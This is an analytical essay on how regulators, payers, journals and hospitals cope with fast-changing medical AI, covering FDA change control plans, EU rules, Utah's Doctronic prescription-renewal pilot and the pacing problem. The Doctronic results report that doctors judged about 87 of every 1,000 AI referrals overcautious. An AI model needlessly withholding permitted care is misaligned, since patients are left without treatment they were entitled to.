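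The recent evidence counts most against her assumption that a general method should not be expected to progress faster than a narrow one. On medical questions, general models improved faster than any specialised program had and overtook products built for doctors. Her prediction that different skills would advance at different times has held up much better. METR's time horizons differ by a factor of 40 to 100 between domains, and general models still trail qualified radiologists at reading scans.

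Chess is a new test of her argument, and it is less prone to selection effects because nobody chose it expecting language models to master it soon. Estimated ratings for general models went from about 1750 in 2023 to at most 2250 in late 2026, though the rating scales differ and companies have little reason to train their models for chess. These models have been within the human range for at least three years and remain more than 600 points below the human record.

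How long general AI takes to cross the human range therefore depends on its slowest important skills. If models' horizon in a skill is 100 times shorter than in mathematics, that skill is between six and seven doublings behind. Reaching today's level in mathematics will take just over two years if the horizon doubles every four months, or about eleven years if it improves only as fast as Tesla's self-driving software.

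## How regulators, payers and journals handle software that keeps changing

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. Brodeur and colleagues tested it on diagnostic cases and posted their results three months later, but *Science* did not publish them until 30 April 2026. By then, as the researchers noted, newer models had replaced o1-preview. The table estimates how much the best models had improved, using the rate of 14 points a year that Epoch reports for its Capabilities Index.

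| Date | Event | Days since release | Estimated rise in the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview | 0 | 0 |
| 14 December 2024 | Researchers post the preprint | 93 | 4 points |
| 30 April 2026 | *Science* publishes the study | 595 | 23 points |

For comparison, GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra are 17 points apart. But the index measures general ability, so a 23-point rise does not mean that diagnosis improved by a similar amount. Microsoft's diagnostic system scored no higher with GPT-5 than with o3, so an old result can still be roughly accurate for newer models.

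The study also improved during the wait. The abstract of the preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, lists five experiments and does not mention emergency patients. The published version adds the real patients from Boston and drops "superhuman" from its title.

Nori and colleagues at Microsoft changed models between the preprint and the journal version. They posted their results with o3 in mid-2025, about ten weeks after its release. The *Science* version of October 2026 relied mainly on GPT-5, which was then 14 months old; o3 would have been 18 months old. Switching was fairly easy because Microsoft's test runs automatically, so a new model can attempt every case without any doctors. Brodeur and colleagues used doctors as graders and would have had to ask them to grade a new model's answers. The drawback of switching is that the peer-reviewed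 score does not confirm the preprint's, which came from a different model.

Trials with human participants tend to use even older models. GPT-4 was 19 months old when Goh and colleagues published their trial and almost three years old when Everett and colleagues published theirs. The chatbots in the Oxford study of the public were about 21 months old. These few trials are not a representative sample, but they suggest that a new trial usually tests a model that most people have stopped using.

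### Device review in the United States

Under American law, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Whether a program counts as a device can therefore depend on what the company claims for it. The FDA has three main routes to market for medical devices.

| Route | Which devices use it | FDA's target for its own review | Typical total time |
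|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Those similar to a device already on sale | 90 days | About 5 months |
| De Novo | New types with low or moderate risk | 150 days | About a year |
| Premarket approval | High-risk devices | 180 days, or 320 with an outside panel | A year or more |

The targets exclude the time a company spends answering the FDA's questions, so the totals are longer. IDx-DR used the De Novo route because no similar device existed. Once the FDA has authorised the first device of a type, later ones can use the 510(k) route.

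FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* found that 1,195 of the 1,247 AI devices then on the FDA's list, or 96%, had 510(k) clearance. The FDA authorised 253 AI devices in 2024 alone, compared with ten in the first ten years of the list. A 510(k) applicant must show that its product is about as safe and effective as an older one. It usually does not have to show that patients do better, so the list's rapid growth is weak evidence of medical benefit.

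By September 2026, the FDA's list of AI medical devices had 1,614 entries, 76% of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). MedTech Dive notes that AI devices are becoming more common in cardiology and neurology. But many specialties that treat large numbers of patients still have few AI devices, according to a study described in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*.

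The totals are approximate. For the period to the end of 2025, Youn analysed 1,430 devices, while an earlier edition of IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* cites 1,451. The FDA builds its list by searching public summaries for AI-related terms and warns that the list is not comprehensive. A product can also appear more than once if the company needed a new clearance for a major update.

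### Approving an update before it exists

A company normally needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Retraining a neural network can easily be such a change. If every retraining took five months to clear, a company might leave a known fault in place or save its corrections for one large update.

In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA a way round this problem, the predetermined change control plan. It works as follows:

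1. The company lists the changes it expects to make, such as supporting a new camera.
2. It writes a protocol that sets out what data it will collect, how it will retrain the software, which tests the new version must pass and how it will release the update.
3. It assesses the risks of each change and of several changes together.
4. The FDA reviews the plan with the device and authorises both.
5. The company makes a change and runs the tests. If the new version passes, the company can release it without another submission. If it fails, the company cannot release it under the plan.

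DeepMind's eye system shows how such a plan might work, although DeepMind never took it through this process. Suppose the plan allowed new scanners if the system chose the wrong referral for at most 6% of test patients. After retraining, the error rate was 3.4% on the Heidelberg scanner and 9.8% on the Zeiss. Under that limit, DeepMind could have released the Heidelberg update but not the Zeiss one.

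Even the Heidelberg result is uncertain, because it is based on four errors in 116 scans, and the 95% confidence interval for the error rate extends to about 8.6%. A careful plan would therefore set the number of test scans as well as the pass mark.

The company could not use the plan to add glaucoma to the diseases the system screens for, or to sell the system for patients to use at home. Those changes would alter what the device is for or who uses it, so the company would need to go back to the FDA.

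A plan is harder to write for a product built on another company's language model, because nobody can describe in advance how the next model will differ. A newer model can also be worse at a particular task, as GPT-5.5 was on Microsoft's NEJM cases when it worked without the diagnostic panel. A required test would catch such a decline only on the tasks it covers.

### Decision support and general chatbots

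Some medical software does not need device review. Under a 2016 law, decision-support software is not a device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with ordinary medical information, such as notes and test results. It must give its recommendations to a health professional, and it must let that person check the basis for each one so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

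The FDA revised its guidance on this law in January 2026. The 2022 version treated software that gave one specific recommendation as a device. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The change suits language models, which often give a single answer with reasons. A program that reads scans, such as RADAR, would still be a device.

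The exemption assumes that doctors will check the reasons, but doctors who can check them may not do so. In the ALLIANCE trial, many doctors seemed to rely too heavily on Prof. Valmed. A language model's written explanation can also be persuasive without showing how the model reached its answer.

Software that advises patients directly does not qualify for the exemption, because patients receive its advice without a professional in between. General chatbots have mostly stayed outside device review anyway, because their makers do not claim a medical purpose. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said the product was not meant for diagnosis or treatment. People still ask chatbots for medical advice, so the medical AI that the public can most easily reach can change at any time without the FDA examining the new version.

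### Europe and Britain

In the European Union, most software that helps doctors diagnose or treat patients needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess devices. Getting a first certificate typically takes 12 to 18 months. The certificate shows that the product meets the device rules, but it does not show that doctors diagnose better with it. Prof. Valmed had been on the market for 18 months when the disappointing ALLIANCE results appeared.

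A device that needs such a certificate because of its AI also counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, which adds requirements for training data, record-keeping and human oversight. Companies complained that they would have to satisfy two overlapping sets of rules. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed regulating medical AI mainly through device law. In July 2026 a separate law postponed the high-risk requirements for products such as medical devices until August 2028.

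The AI Act also has a counterpart to the American change control plan. If a company describes future changes at the first assessment, it can make them later without a new assessment. The postponement of the high-risk rules delays this option along with the new duties. Until those rules apply, companies must follow the device rules, under which a significant change usually requires another review by the notified body.

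Britain still uses rules derived from older European law. These put much medical software in the lowest risk class, where makers can declare their own products compliant. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) plans to move more software into higher classes. Since 2024 it has also run AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and the regulator test new products together, though taking part does not amount to approval. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to recommend a new framework for AI in healthcare. The recommendations are due in 2026, and any new law would come later.

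### How a new service gets a price

Payers do not have to cover a device that regulators have authorised for sale. In the United States, a new service first needs a billing code from a panel of the American Medical Association (AMA). The panel can issue a temporary code for an emerging service, but temporary codes usually have no national price. For a permanent code, the panel asks for published evidence, widespread use and, where the law requires it, FDA authorisation.

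A committee of doctors then estimates the work and expense involved and recommends a number of relative value units. Medicare decides the final number and multiplies it by a dollar rate to get the price. It proposes prices in the summer, confirms them in the autumn and applies them from 1 January. Private insurers negotiate their own prices. The process often takes 18 months to two years, and IDx-DR waited 33 months between being authorised and getting its code.

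A new product can struggle to meet the requirement for widespread use, because clinics are slow to adopt a service that nobody pays for. A billing code describes a service, such as an AI examination of the retina, and payers normally pay the same for an old version of the software as for a better one. Companies therefore don't have to apply again after each update, but they also have no direct financial reason to prove that the update helped.

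A company can avoid waiting for insurers by charging patients directly. Doctronic, a start-up whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah, initially charged $4 per renewal, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review. It still needed the state to set aside its licensing law.

### Utah's AI prescription renewals

American states decide who may practise medicine, and they license only people. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains that a 2024 law lets Utah officials agree not to enforce certain rules against a company while it tests an AI service. Doctronic signed such an agreement in October 2025, and the state announced it in January 2026.

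The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The agreement lasts 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more. Either party can end it at any time. The AI may renew prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. The original list of 192 drugs included common allergy tablets, but also antidepressants, blood thinners and flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms.

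A patient first proves their identity and photographs the label or pill bottle. Doctronic checks the prescription against Surescripts, an electronic prescription network. The AI then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any blood tests the patient should have had. If the answers fit the guidelines, it sends the pharmacy a renewal marked as coming from an AI. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

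Human review decreases in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The signed agreement specifies 250 patients in all, but news reports give different versions of these phases, including a threshold of 250 prescriptions for each class of drug.

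The first two phases can find common errors but not rare ones. If doctors checked one renewal for each of 250 patients and found no dangerous mistakes, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. With no dangerous mistakes in 1,250 patients, it could be as high as 0.24%. The third phase is much weaker. If the AI handled 2,000 renewals a month and two were dangerous, a 5% sample would miss both about 90% of the time, though pharmacists might still notice them.

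### What the pilot has found

Fierce Healthcare reported in *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that the program was still in phase one seven months after launch. The results from the first five months came from Doctronic's own doctors and were based on a small sample. The table shows the percentages as cases per 1,000 requests.

| AI's decision | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
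|---|---|---|
| Renew the prescription (720) | 655 | 65, wanted more information |
| Pass the case to a doctor (280) | 193 | 87, thought the AI too cautious |

Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. The figure rises to 97% if renewals approved by either of two doctors count as appropriate. But the second doctor reviewed only the cases in which the first had wanted more information, so the second review could only raise the figure. The 91% is therefore the better guide to how often the AI would have acted when a doctor would have waited.

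Agreement between the AI and a doctor also does not prove that a renewal was safe, because a doctor who sees only what the AI gathered may miss the same problem. Doctronic's original application also used agreement as evidence, citing a company study of 500 urgent-care visits in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Moreover, urgent care is a different task from renewing long-term medicines.

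About three months into the pilot, the state's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system had found possible vulnerabilities, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit because it had left most of those measurements for later phases. The state has since begun an independent review.

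The pilot's weakest point is how it handles updates. Doctronic promises in its proposal to improve the software regularly based on clinical results and new evidence, but it does not set a test that each new version must pass before release. Adam Oskowitz, a founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would reduce the 87 overcautious referrals but might also let through more cases that need a doctor. The agreement rates from phase one would then come from settings Doctronic no longer used. A change control plan of the kind the FDA reviews would require new tests before such a change.

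The FDA declined to comment in January, saying the issue was outside its remit. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the agency has signalled it does not plan to intervene. That leaves Utah as the main regulator of software that makes treatment decisions without a doctor.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to how the state used that power. In April it wrote that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and it asked the state to suspend the pilot. The board argued that a renewal is a clinical decision because a doctor has to consider whether the drug is still safe and effective. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor was reviewing every refill in phase one. This addresses the board's concern about immediate danger, but not about the later phases. The two sides now have a joint working group, and the state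 has dropped two drugs from the list.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* describes two further criticisms from Michelle Mello of Stanford, whose commentary *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* appeared in 2026. She finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's responsibility if the AI injures someone. The agreement preserves patients' right to sue, and Doctronic has malpractice insurance, but a court would still have to decide what standard of care applies to a program. Mello also warns that companies may expand a product with less scrutiny after its first approval. The agreement allows this, because the office's director can approve changes to Doctronic's proposal in writing after consulting the licensing division.

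Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, has proposed licensing clinical AI against common standards, much as states license doctors. But a company can replace a program's underlying model overnight, while a doctor's knowledge changes gradually after the licensing exam, so an AI licence would need to specify which changes require a new exam.

In October 2026, Utah announced three more pilots. In one, an app from Nolla Health chooses among eight acne creams and gels and writes the prescription itself. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that doctors will review the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance and the next 400 patients' afterwards, then at least 10% each month. Nolla met the licensing board before approval, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. FOX 13's *Utah launches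 health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that the state has also recruited independent evaluators and that the new pilot for prescription renewals has clearer terms on liability.

### How long each institution takes

OpenAI released a new general model about every two months between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, counting intermediate versions such as GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The table compares that interval with the durations above. The last column shows how dated the evidence may be by the end of each process. It does not count missed reviews, because a new model does not force a journal or regulator to start again. Some steps happen one after another, so a product that needs both FDA authorisation and a billing code can wait much longer than the time shown in any single row.

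| Institution | Step | Usual or observed time | OpenAI releases in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | One general model to the next | About 2 months | 1 |
| *Science* | Preprint to publication, for the two diagnosis studies | About 16 months | 8 |
| FDA | 510(k) clearance | About 5 months | 2 or 3 |
| FDA | De Novo authorisation | About a year | 6 |
| FDA | Update under an authorised change plan | No new review, only the company's tests | Depends on the tests |
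| EU notified bodies | First certificate | 12 to 18 months | 6 to 9 |
| AMA and Medicare | Application to a permanent code and price | 18 to 24 months | 9 to 12 |
| Utah | Doctronic's first phase | More than 7 months | At least 3 |

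## Whether slow institutions should speed up

A company can release several AI models in the time a journal or regulator takes to assess one. Scholars of law and technology call this kind of mismatch the pacing problem. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), the law professor Gary Marchant argued that technology was speeding up while legislatures, regulators and courts were slowing down. As a result, outdated rules governed some problems and no rules governed others.

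Laws can become outdated because they are poorly drafted, not only because institutions are slow. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) describes how the US Congress tied clean-air requirements to a particular ozone standard, although the same law required regulators to keep revising that standard. Congress could have avoided the conflict by drafting the law better, without acting any faster.

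In medicine, the argument that institutions should speed up depends on four claims:

1. AI is quickly getting better at medical tasks.
2. Better test scores lead to better care.
3. Delay costs lives or leaves harmful uses unregulated.
4. Faster procedures would protect patients almost as well as slow ones.

### Test scores and ordinary care

AI's scores on medical tests have risen fast, but a new release does not always improve them. Microsoft's diagnostic system did about as well on NEJM cases with o3 as with GPT-5.5, which came out a year later. A hospital that ignored every release in between would have missed very little on this measure.

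The link between a model's test scores and patient care is the weakest part of the argument. In the trials described earlier, doctors using the model closed between a tenth and nine-tenths of the gap between their performance and the model's, and no trial of a language model has yet shown a clear improvement in patients' health.

Reliability is part of the reason. Margondai and colleagues note that unsupervised work needs near-perfect reliability, far above the 50% success rate used for METR's best-known figures. On METR's curve, with its average slope, a model that completes half of the tasks that take a person 40 hours would complete 99% only of tasks that take a person about 12 minutes. This extrapolates beyond what METR's data can support, and the tasks are not medical. But it suggests why a model that does well on long tasks may still need frequent checking on a hospital ward.

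### Where the 17-year figure comes from

People who want faster procedures often say that research takes 17 years to reach medical practice. The usual source is a 2000 paper by Balas and Boren, who added up delays that other researchers had measured at separate stages rather than following discoveries from the laboratory to the clinic. One of those studies gave a range of 6 to 13 years, and allowing for that range makes the total 17 to 23 years.

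Two other publications also give a figure of 17 years. Grant and colleagues (2003) traced five advances in the care of newborn babies back through four generations of scientific papers. Those generations spanned 13 years for one advance, 21 for another and 17 for the other three. Wratschko (2009) gave 17 years as the upper limit for getting a drug from discovery to sale. Because the three figures measure different things, their agreement is no evidence that any of them is right.

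Research Impact Canada's *17 years from research to impact* reports more recent and lower figures from Hong Kong, an average of 14 years for health research and about 12 for clinical medicine. These figures come from case studies of research that had an impact, so they leave out findings that never reached patients. The evidence supports "more than a decade" but not a figure as precise as 17 years.

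A single figure for the total delay also does not separate useful checks from wasted time, or identify which stage institutions should speed up. Retinal software, for example, got FDA authorisation within two years of matching ophthalmologists. American clinics then hardly used it, and faster authorisation would not have changed that.

Delay reduces the return on medical research. One estimate put the return on British heart research, in health benefits, at 9% a year, assuming a 17-year lag. The return rose to 13% with a lag of ten years and fell to 6% with a lag of 25. But doctors can also adopt a treatment too soon. For 25 years they widely gave lidocaine to heart-attack patients as a preventive drug, with no evidence that it worked.

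### When testing takes too long

Elizabeth Nolan Brown argues in the August 2026 issue of Reason magazine that AI could help patients more if the law allowed it. One of her examples is a Mayo Clinic program that detected pancreatic cancer on CT scans an average of 475 days before doctors diagnosed it. If earlier treatment would save those patients, some will die while waiting for a trial. But the researchers used old scans, so they could not show that anyone would live longer.

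A simple calculation shows when waiting is worth it. Suppose a new tool has a 60% chance of saving 100 lives a year and a 40% chance of causing 50 extra deaths a year, and that something better will replace it after ten years. Suppose also that only a trial can reveal the harm, and that a trial always gives the right answer.

| Choice | Expected lives saved over ten years |
|---|---|
| Adopt now, without testing | 400 |
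| Test for one year, then adopt if it works | 540 |
| Test for five years, then adopt if it works | 300 |

A one-year trial is better than no trial, but a five-year trial is worse than none. With these numbers, testing is worthwhile only if it takes less than a third of the tool's useful life. A tool that stays useful for 18 months would need a trial shorter than six months. Fast progress therefore strengthens the case for quick tests, although a greater risk of harm would justify a longer wait.

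Institutions can save some of this time without weakening the tests. John Ioannidis studied AIDS trials run between 1986 and 1996 and found that researchers typically took 1.4 years after finishing a trial to submit the results to a journal. Cutting that delay would not have made patients less safe.

The COVID-19 vaccines are the best-known case of a faster process. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* asks why getting from research to a vaccine in use might take 17 months instead of 17 years. Britain authorised the first vaccine in December 2020, about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Companies still ran large trials, but they overlapped the stages of development and started manufacturing before they had results. Governments took on much of the financial risk, which they are unlikely to do for every software update.

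Some delays are a necessary part of testing. In the MASAI breast-screening trial, counting the cancers that screening had missed required up to two years of follow-up, which better administration could not have shortened. Faster procedures therefore protect patients equally well when they cut time from paperwork and queues, but not when they cut it from follow-up.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* that people could easily change a technology early in its life, but do not yet know what harm it will do. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, as quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018). Once people know the harm, change is slow and expensive.

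A technology becomes harder to change partly because people organise their work around it. For example, a screening service that lets AI replace its second reader may train fewer radiologists. If the software later proved worse than expected, the service could switch it off in a day but would need years to train enough radiologists to replace it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that once a technology is established, groups with an interest in keeping it resist control.

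*Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) explains that Collingridge preferred technologies whose mistakes people can find quickly and correct cheaply, rather than concluding that regulators must predict the future. That favours small units, short lead times, low fixed costs and several available options. But flexible arrangements often lose the savings that come with scale. Genus and Stirling criticise him for not saying how to decide who counts as affected and should have a say.

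### The case for slow adoption

The fullest argument against rushing is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean that AI will resemble electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in control.

"AI as Normal Technology" separates inventing new methods, such as language models, from developing products and from people adopting them, and argues that each has its own limit on how fast it can happen. A better model can appear overnight, but a company still has to build a useful product with it, and workers have to change their habits and learn what can go wrong.

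Reorganizing around a new technology can take decades, as it did with electricity. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had barely affected productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they trained and managed workers.

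Narayanan and Kapoor think generative AI is following a similar path. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used it, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so developers may have to learn separately for each field, or even each hospital, how to make AI useful.

A further limit in safety-critical fields is that systems cannot learn freely from mistakes that hurt people. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars needed more than two decades of increasingly realistic practice. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

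Their main medical example is a tool from Epic, a company that sells patient-record software. The tool was meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. One sign it had learned to use was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which often meant the doctor already suspected sepsis.

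Hospitals were already using the sepsis tool when outsiders discovered how badly it worked, so it is good evidence for careful testing but poor evidence that safety-critical fields adopt AI slowly. A history of slow adoption also doesn't show that today's pace is right. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call worries about excessive bureaucracy credible, and they say governments will have to act for society to get AI's benefits.

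They recommend resilience, which means preparing to limit harm when something goes wrong, rather than trying to predict every risk. Their proposals include early warning systems, compulsory reporting of harmful incidents and more technical expertise in government. These measures would help whether AI advances quickly or slowly.

### Replies, and the chatbots already in use

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay by a blogger who writes as oliviahelens, objects that a technology isn't normal just because its effects are gradual at first. But she concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035.

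History does not guarantee the same pace either. Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* notes that farming took thousands of years to spread and industry took centuries, and guesses that AI will take decades. That would be faster than any earlier transition of this size, but still slow enough for hospitals to adapt.

For medicine, the strongest reply is that many people have not waited for hospitals to adopt AI. Patients ask general chatbots about their symptoms, and a hospital cannot stop them from doing so at home by refusing to buy a product. Most of the doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues had already used a language model. In Pew surveys cited by Margondai and colleagues, 31% of American adults reported interacting with AI several times a day.

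Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that people who have tried a chatbot may rarely rely on it. Rare use matters less for safety than for productivity, because someone who asks a single question during a brain haemorrhage and gets bad advice could die. Slow approval of medical products may push people towards general chatbots, which regulators have mostly left alone.

Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, makes the related point that the case for treating AI as normal is no reason to oppose laws that address the harms it causes now. Legislatures can also pass such laws quickly. Reason reports that Illinois passed a law in 2025 that bars AI from providing therapy, and that Nevada bans AI systems from implying that they can provide professional mental health care. It is unclear whether these laws protect people, since someone in distress can still use a general chatbot.

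### Four ways to respond

Institutions could respond to fast-changing software in at least four ways.

| Response | What it requires | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a procedure for making changes | Tests and pass marks set in advance | The tests miss what got worse |
| Run standing trials that new models can join | Shared records, steady funding and many patients | A model is obsolete before the trial can judge it |
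| Set rules that take effect at a measured capability | A trusted test and an independent tester | A high score does not mean better care |
| Slow the technology itself | Agreement and verification among rivals | Some developers do not take part |

The FDA's change control plans already follow the first approach, and journals could copy it. Reviewers would approve a test once, and researchers would then publish a score for each new model. This would suit automated tests such as Microsoft's, though a company could tune its models to a test it knew in advance.

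A standing trial gives better evidence. Britain's RECOVERY trial randomly assigned COVID-19 patients to several treatments, and researchers added new treatments while it was running. An AI version could randomise patient visits between the current model and a newer one. But a trial that needed 139,000 patients, the estimate from Nairobi, would take about 14 months if clinics enrolled 10,000 a month, and OpenAI would release about seven models in that time. Researchers could compare individual models on common outcomes, such as diagnostic errors, but to study deaths they would probably have to combine results from several models. The combined results would show whether using up-to-date models helps patients, but not whether a particular model is safe.

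Rules tied to capability are less precise than they sound because they depend on the chosen baseline. If a rule had let programs work with less supervision once they beat general doctors on NEJM cases, INTERNIST-1 might have qualified in 1982, even though its creators judged it too unreliable for clinical use. A safer rule would use a high score only as grounds for starting a trial.

The proposal to slow the technology comes from within the AI industry. *Pacing the Frontier*, a staff letter of July 2026, called for it, and in September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating globally, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, a report by the news agency ANI.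 Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators on its own, but the other steps need rivals to agree.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objections to restricting access to powerful AI also apply to a slowdown. The technical knowledge is already widespread and training costs keep falling, so enforcement would become harder. A slowdown would also do little for the backlog in medicine. Clinics in Nairobi were still testing a two-year-old model in 2026, and American clinics rarely use retinal software that has worked well for years. Other dangers, such as hacking, may be good reasons to slow AI, but medicine's difficulty in keeping up is a weak reason.

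For hospitals, the most useful combination is change procedures and standing trials. A procedure can stop an update that fails basic tests, and a trial can then show whether the remaining updates help patients.

### A hospital's five-year purchase

A hypothetical hospital wants software to check doctors' notes for missed diagnoses, and expects it to save $600,000 a year in staff time and avoided errors. The supplier offers either a five-year contract at $400,000 a year, with no right to cancel, or a series of one-year contracts at $480,000 a year.

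Under the slow assumption, nothing much better appears for five years. Under the fast assumption, a rival product worth $1 million a year arrives after two years at the same price, and switching to it costs $250,000. The hospital should also consider the possibility that the software does not help at all and that the hospital only learns this after a year.

| What happens | Net gain, five-year contract | Net gain, one-year contracts |
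|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | $1.0 million | $0.6 million |
| Fast progress | $1.0 million | $1.55 million |
| The software does not help | −$2.0 million | −$0.48 million |

If the software is sure to work, the hospital should choose one-year contracts only when it thinks fast progress is at least 42% likely. But if the chance that the software will not help is above about 21%, one-year contracts are better even if the hospital expects no progress. A risk of that size is plausible, since Epic's sepsis tool and Prof. Valmed both disappointed in use. The hospital therefore does not need to settle how fast AI will improve before it decides.

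These figures are invented, and a bigger discount for the long contract could reverse the answer. The hospital could also ask for the five-year price with the right to leave each year. Even if that right added $80,000 a year, the hospital would pay no more than it would under one-year contracts.

Other purchases are worth making under either assumption. Good cameras, reliable networks and a record system that can connect to different products will stay useful whichever supplier the hospital ends up using. So will a private collection of the hospital's own past cases with confirmed diagnoses. With 400 such cases, staff could usually detect a rise in accuracy from 80% to 88%, and they could run the same test on every new product before using it on patients.
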